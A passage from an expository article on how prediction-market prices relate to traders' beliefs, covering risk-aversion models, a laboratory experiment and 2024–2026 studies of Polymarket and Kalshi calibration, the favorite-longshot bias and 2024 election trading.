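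He and Treich also found that in a market with more than two outcomes, an outcome's price can differ from the probability that every trader gives it. Suppose two traders with exponential utility both give outcome A a probability of 0.4. One gives B and C probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0.5 and 0.1. He and Treich's formula takes the geometric mean of the traders' probabilities for each outcome, then scales the means to sum to 1. The means for B and C are 0.224 each, which add up to less than 0.6, so the scaling raises the price of A to 0.472. If the exchange replaces the contracts on B and C with a single contract against A, the price of A returns to 0.40. Under log utility, it is 0.40 with either set of contracts. This matters for elections with many candidates, where traders may agree about the favorite and disagree about the others.

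When traders have outside stakes in the event, the price can differ from the mean belief even under log utility. In the earlier example, the mean belief was 0.50 but the price was 0.40, because traders would already be $50 richer if the event happened, and an extra dollar would be worth less to them then. This happens even if all traders have the same belief and nobody trades. Someone who sees only the price cannot distinguish this market from one in which the mean belief is 0.40 and traders have no outside stakes.

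### How an opening price responds to news

The price can also respond too weakly to news. In *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (2014, published in final form in 2015), Ottaviani and Sørensen considered traders who start with different beliefs and then see the same public evidence before they trade. They proved that if traders' absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer, the opening price moves less than a single Bayesian's belief would, even though every trader interprets the evidence correctly. The condition holds for log utility, which they use as an example.

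Suppose two traders with log utility and $100 each have beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9. Without news, the price would be 0.50. If, before trading, they both see evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it will not, their odds triple. The first trader's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a belief of 0.25, and the second's rise from 9:1 to 27:1, a belief of 0.964. The price is the mean of these beliefs, 0.607. A single Bayesian who started at 0.50 would have reached 0.75.

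This is consistent with the result on settled bets, where the traders' beliefs stayed fixed and their shares of the money changed. Here their beliefs change, but each still has half of the money because they have not yet bet. A Bayesian who was unsure which of the two to trust would revise both the beliefs and the weight given to each trader, since evidence for the event also favors the trader who expected it.

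If the traders bet before the news comes, the difference disappears. At 0.50 the optimist buys 160 contracts from the pessimist. When the price rises to 0.75, the optimist has gained $40 and the pessimist has lost $40. The new wealth-weighted mean is (140 × 0.964 + 60 × 0.25)/200 = 0.75, so neither wants to trade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that, in their model, the price always responds to further news exactly as Bayes' rule requires once traders have taken their positions. The underreaction they describe therefore applies to opening prices and is less of a concern for a contract that has traded for months.

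The size of the effect depends on how much traders disagree. With beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same news moves the opening price to 0.676 under log utility and 0.634 with risk-neutral traders. With exponential utility it moves to 0.75, because wealth does not affect those traders' demand. (*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds that the price also settles at a geometric mean when such traders trade one after another with an automated market maker.) But the opening price under exponential utility is not the mean belief, so no utility function gives an opening price that always equals the mean belief and also responds to news like a single Bayesian.

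Ottaviani and Sørensen propose that underreaction explains the favorite-longshot bias. When good news makes an event a favorite, its price rises too little. Unlike Ali's explanation, this one does not require the typical bettor to be right. It still requires some standard of accuracy, because the comparison with actual frequencies works only if the observer's starting probability is right on average.

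### A laboratory test of caution

In theory, then, γ should visibly affect prices. Filippin and Mantovani (2023), in *Risk aversion and information aggregation in binary-asset markets*, tested this with 220 students in Milan. They measured each student's caution by offering a gamble that paid 2.5 times the stake or nothing, with equal chances. They then split each session at the median, which gave ten cautious and ten bold markets of 11 traders each. The average γ was 1.19 in the cautious markets and 0.23 in the bold ones.

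Each market ran for 12 rounds. Each round, the computer chose one of four urns, containing 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a contract paid 100 units if most of the marbles were blue. Each student saw a number within five of the true count, reported a probability for each urn, and submitted orders from a new budget of 1,000 units. A single auction then set one price for everyone. Because the experimenters knew what each student had seen, they could calculate what the price should be at any level of caution.

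| Blue marbles in the urn | Predicted price, log utility (mean belief) | Predicted price, risk-neutral | Average actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 28.8 | 45.5 | 40.6 |
| 49 | 40.9 | 50 | 43.2 |
| 51 | 59.1 | 50 | 50.6 |
| 53 | 71.2 | 54.5 | 56.0 |

Caution reduced individual orders, as predicted. The boldest quarter of students wanted to trade 27% more contracts than the most cautious quarter. But caution did not have the predicted effect on prices, which should have been further from 50 in the cautious markets, by about 7 units for the two middle urns and 13 for the outer two. The two groups of markets did not differ significantly for three of the urns, and for the fourth they differed in the opposite direction to the prediction. With ten markets in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a 7-unit effect but had a good chance of detecting a 13-unit one.

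The actual prices look like those of nearly risk-neutral traders, but the students did not behave that way. On average they committed only 53% of their budgets, and their orders implied a median γ of 1.86. Prices stayed near 50 because students acted as if they knew less than they did, which Filippin and Mantovani call operational conservatism. Students whose evidence implied a probability of two thirds reported an average belief of 76%, but they switched from buying to selling at a price of about 55.

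One possible explanation is that students discounted their own evidence because they expected the price to reflect other people's. To check this, the experimenters had another 38 students submit orders at randomly drawn prices, which could not reflect anyone's evidence. Their orders did not differ significantly from those of the original students, so learning from the price probably wasn't the cause.

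This result casts doubt on inferring traders' caution from prices, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz did with football contracts. It also casts doubt on reading prices as mean beliefs, because with 53 blue marbles the price was 15 units below the mean belief that the evidence warranted. The traders were students playing for about €16 each, and they did not learn the outcomes until the end, so wealth could not shift during the experiment from timid traders to those who were right. Experienced traders with their own money at risk may make fuller use of what they know.

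## Evidence from Polymarket and Kalshi, 2024–2026

Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, and Kalshi, which holds a US federal license, have generated hundreds of millions of trades. Researchers can test calibration directly because the records include the price of each trade and, once the contract settles, the outcome. The wealth-weighted formula is much harder to test. Trade records show which side a trader took and at what price, but seldom the probability the trader had in mind, and an account on one exchange doesn't show how rich its owner is. The best available evidence on whose beliefs influence prices is indirect and comes from studies of who trades and how much.

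### Cheap contracts on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned, before fees, if the buyer had held the contract until it settled. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned between 0.3% and 0.8%, depending on how one averages them. For purchases below 10 cents, the method of averaging changes the sign:

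| Method of averaging | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Payout frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | −0.23 points |
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.24 points |
| Each parent event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.20 points |

A parent event is a heading under which Polymarket lists related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. If one parent event has ten contracts on which longshot buyers lose 10%, and two others each have a single contract on which they gain 15%, the average contract loses 5.8% but the average parent event gains 6.7%. In Polymarket's records, parent events with many contracts also tend to have lower longshot returns, so counting each parent event once, rather than each contract once, raises the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Weighting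 parent events by the money spent on longshots then lowers it by 23.4 points, because buyers spent the most where longshots did badly.

The pooled figure best describes what buyers lost per dollar, but its confidence interval includes zero. The second row is more relevant to someone looking up the price of one contract, and for that reader the last column matters more than the return. Contracts below 10 cents paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, even though the average return was negative. This can happen because the return is the error divided by the price. If contracts at 1 cent pay out 0.5% of the time and contracts at 8 cents pay out 9% of the time, the average error is +0.25 points, but the average return is −19%.

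The pooled loss of 19.3% also corresponds to an error of only about 0.2 percentage points in probability, since the average price in that calculation was 1.17 cents and the contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. The errors were larger in the middle of the price range. With contracts weighted equally, those bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. For anyone who reads prices as probabilities, these errors matter more than the large percentage losses on longshots.

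The pattern also differs between subjects. In politics, longshots lost 16.3% with contracts weighted equally and 46.2% with purchases pooled. In crypto, they lost 14.8% and 12.6%, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. Weather longshots lost 25.2% by the first method but gained 24.7% by the second. Longshots in sports, which supplied more than half of the settled contracts, had positive returns by both methods, but the pooled estimate is too imprecise to be of much use, with a confidence interval from −75% to +111%.

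### Subject and time to expiry

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration on both exchanges with a single number, the slope b. If there is no general tilt toward yes or no, then

actual odds = (market odds)^b.

A slope of 1 means that prices are calibrated. Above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, as in the favorite-longshot bias, and below 1 they are too extreme. These are the slopes for Kalshi, from trades up to the end of 2025:

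| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before closing | 2–7 days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A political contract at 70 cents has market odds of 7 to 3. With a slope of 1.83, the actual odds are about 4.7 to 1, a probability of 83%. This calculation leaves out any general tilt toward yes or no. But a method that assumes no particular curve gives a similar result, with political contracts at 75 cents paying out about 89% of the time over all horizons. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50 cents, with an average slope of 1.45.

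All trades in a contract share one outcome, so millions of trades can make such estimates look more certain than they are. Le found that allowing for this made the standard errors roughly 50 times as large, and that about half of the variation in slopes was noise. The political result still holds after the correction, but many of the smaller differences in the table may not.

Calibration can also change within a few hours. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices were close to calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the market closed. But in the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing positions were overpaying for insurance.

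Part of this pattern may come from measuring time backward from the end of the game. When a losing hockey team ties the score late, the game goes to overtime, so trades made just before the goal no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades left in that window come disproportionately from games in which the comeback failed. A trader watching the game does not know whether the comeback will fail, so the 30 cents he paid may have been reasonable at the time.

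Weather markets can have the opposite of the usual bias. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that in daily temperature contracts for ten cities, favorites priced at 75 to 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before the day's peak temperature. Longshots were also overpriced two days ahead, but by less than one point. The result for favorites agrees with the low slopes for Kalshi's weather contracts shortly before closing.

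### Makers and takers on Kalshi

The theory of the equilibrium price assumes that everyone trades at one price, but Kalshi usually has two. A "maker" posts an offer, and a "taker" accepts it. On May 7, 2025, takers could pay 32 cents for a contract that US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April, or 72 cents for the opposite contract. The two prices add up to $1.04, so the implied probability was anywhere from 28% to 32%.

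Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices from the last ten days before closing for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts below 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return. The average return was about −20%, even though one side's loss is the other side's gain before fees. This is because the average gives a 5-cent purchase the same weight as the 95-cent purchase on the other side, and a third of the prices were at or below 10 cents.

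Both makers and takers lost money on longshots, but takers lost more. Bürgi and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people with more extreme beliefs choose to be takers, because they would rather pay a worse price than risk not trading. Disagreement alone does not explain why makers also lose on longshots, so the model also assumes that everyone slightly overestimates small probabilities. The model fits the data well with modest amounts of disagreement and overestimation.

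Polymarket's records support the distinction, though less clearly. With contracts weighted equally, buyers of longshots lost 31.2% when they accepted a seller's offer and 3.5% when they posted their own. With purchases pooled, the losses were 22.2% and 17.6%.

Some of the losses may come more from a preference for betting "yes" than from a preference for low prices. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no", and that market makers profit from this. A trader who always prefers to bet "yes" will buy many overpriced longshots even without preferring low prices.

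### Explanations of the bias

Two old explanations of the favorite-longshot bias differ on whether prices match bettors' beliefs. If bettors enjoy risk, they may pay 3 cents for a contract on a horse they know has a 2% chance of winning, so the price overstates their belief. If they misjudge small probabilities, they may believe the chance is 3%, in which case the price matches their mistaken belief.

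These explanations are hard to distinguish using the prices of simple bets, because either can be made to fit. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, therefore tested whether a theory that explained racetrack bets on the winner could also explain bets on combinations, such as naming the first two horses in order. The evidence favored the explanation that bettors misjudge probabilities.

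The Polymarket evidence is harder to interpret. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22.0% on them, while other accounts lost 20.3% on theirs. The researchers count this against the theory that bettors enjoy risk, but the test is weak because, if longshots are overpriced, everyone who buys them should lose about the same amount per dollar, whatever their reason for buying. People who enjoy risk would buy more longshots, as these accounts did.

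Misjudgment does not explain everything on Polymarket either. If traders generally overrate small probabilities, they should do so in sports as well as politics, and the effect should be clearest at very low prices. However, the errors in probability were smallest at those prices.

A third explanation is that traders dislike having their money tied up. Suppose that safe investments pay 5% a year, the exchange pays no interest, and a contract on a nearly impossible event settles in a year. Betting against the event at a price of 3 cents costs 97 cents and earns at most 3.1%, less than a safe investment, so few people will do it and the price can stay near 5 cents. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen offered this explanation in 2013 for prices on InTrade, an earlier exchange. According to Bürgi and colleagues, Page and Clemen found a favorite-longshot bias in contracts far from settlement but no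 significant errors near closing.

Interest lost on tied-up money probably contributes to the high slopes in contracts with more than a month to run. It cannot explain the bias in the last ten days on Kalshi, or political slopes of about 1.5 one day before closing, when the lost interest is negligible. In some markets, Polymarket lets traders use the same money to back bets against several mutually exclusive outcomes, which should reduce overpricing if tied-up money is the cause. Longshot losses were larger in these markets, at 25.8% compared with 9.8% elsewhere, although the two groups contain different events and may differ for other reasons.

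The underreaction of opening prices that Ottaviani and Sørensen described does not fit the Polymarket data well either. It should matter less once traders have taken positions, but the pooled longshot loss was 28.7% in the quarter of markets with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three.

Gjerstad's explanation, that traders are less cautious than under log utility (γ below 1), correctly predicts the direction of the gap between price and mean belief in political markets, but it has trouble explaining the size. Suppose people with a belief of 0.62 hold 30% of the money and people with a belief of 0.92 hold the other 70%, so the mean belief is 0.83. Risk-neutral traders would produce a price of 0.70, which matches the political contract above, but traders with γ = 0.5 would produce a price of 0.80. Beliefs like these could create a 13-point gap only if traders were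 close to risk-neutral.

Explaining the usual bias by low risk aversion also requires the mean belief to be accurate, which nobody has measured on these exchanges. Risk aversion would also have to differ between markets, because sports prices are nearly calibrated in the last two days and weather favorites are sometimes too expensive. The football and survey data discussed earlier suggested values of γ from 1 to 5, which would not produce the usual bias. Low risk aversion may contribute a little, but errors in beliefs are a more plausible main cause.

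### Whose money set the price in 2024

In autumn 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models did. Critics objected that the traders were mostly young men and did not resemble the electorate. Kalshi gave Harry Crane and Koleman Strumpf anonymized records of its election trading from October 4 to November 5. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), they found that 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30.

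A count of traders, however, is a poor guide to where the money came from, because people who made more than 100 trades were about 5% of users but accounted for 93% of the dollar volume. People who traded only once were 13% of users and accounted for 0.1% of the volume, and they put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris.

Crane and Strumpf used the 2024 vote in each trader's home zip code as a proxy for the trader's own vote, which they did not know. Among people who traded once, those from more Republican areas were more likely to back Republicans, with an estimated partisan gap of 6.8 percentage points. Among those who traded more than 100 times, weighted by volume, the gap was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Most of Kalshi's volume came from strongly Democratic areas, yet its prices favored Trump. These findings are good evidence that the price was not simply the sum of traders'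 political loyalties.

This is weaker evidence for the wealth-weighted formula, because trading volume does not measure wealth. Someone who buys and sells with the same $1,000 a hundred times creates far more volume than someone who buys $10,000 of contracts and keeps them. Under log utility, a millionaire who agrees with the price does not trade, but his belief is still weighted by his wealth. Among people with more than 100 trades, those who held both sides of a contract accounted for about four fifths of the volume. Many of them may have been trying to profit from small price movements without a strong view about the election. Among frequent traders who mainly took one side, a partisan gap of 4.8 points remained.

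Crane and Strumpf write that prediction markets "are not averaging mechanisms" and credit their accuracy to informed marginal traders, as the founders of the Iowa market did. Yet their appendix uses a dollar-weighted mean belief as its benchmark for the price. In that model, each trader's demand is proportional to the difference between their belief and the price, as it is under log utility. The price is then right if the weighted errors in beliefs cancel out, but this is true of any weighted mean by definition. The trading records don't include traders' beliefs, so they can't be used to check whether the errors cancel out.

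To compare forecasts, Crane and Strumpf used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. For the presidential race, averaged over the last month, the results were:

| Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Polymarket, Kalshi, Betfair and UK bookmakers | 0.166 to 0.185 |
| PredictIt, which limits traders to $850 per contract | 0.219 |
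| Three models based on polls | 0.241 to 0.252 |

These scores cover about thirty days but only one outcome. Kalshi's score of 0.185 is what a constant forecast of 57% for Trump would have received, and the models' scores correspond to forecasts of about 50%. If Harris had won, the 57% forecast would have scored about 0.32, and the models would have scored better. The ranking therefore mostly reflects that the markets favored Trump and he won. Even if each candidate had had a 50% chance, the ranking would have been the same half the time.

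The state races add some evidence, but less than the same number of independent races would, because the same polling errors can affect many states at once. Kalshi scored better than the models in all seven battleground states, all of which Trump won. Its lead was smaller in nineteen Senate races, where it scored 0.090, compared with 0.094 for FiveThirtyEight's model and 0.108 for The Economist's (lower is better).

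The House races were the exception. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they attracted only $236,000 in total. Kalshi scored 0.241, barely better than answering 50% every time, while FiveThirtyEight scored a better 0.192. This fits the idea that accurate prices require enough money from people trading for profit, but 24 races over six days are too few to rule out bad luck.

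In October 2024, one rich trader used several accounts to build a position on Trump winning the election at Polymarket, which the Wall Street Journal reported at more than $30 million. The economist Rajiv Sethi at first suspected manipulation, but withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive were known. Over the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5 cents, 2.4 cents above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap the trader caused.

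Under the wealth-weighted formula, one trader could have caused the entire gap between Polymarket's price of 0.595 and Kalshi's price of 0.571. If everyone else on Polymarket had a wealth-weighted mean belief of 0.571, a trader with a belief of 0.80 would need only about a tenth of the traders' combined wealth to raise the price to 0.595. Both prices were for the same event, so at least one of them differed from its probability. Trump's victory is evidence for the higher price, but a single election is not enough to determine which price was closer.
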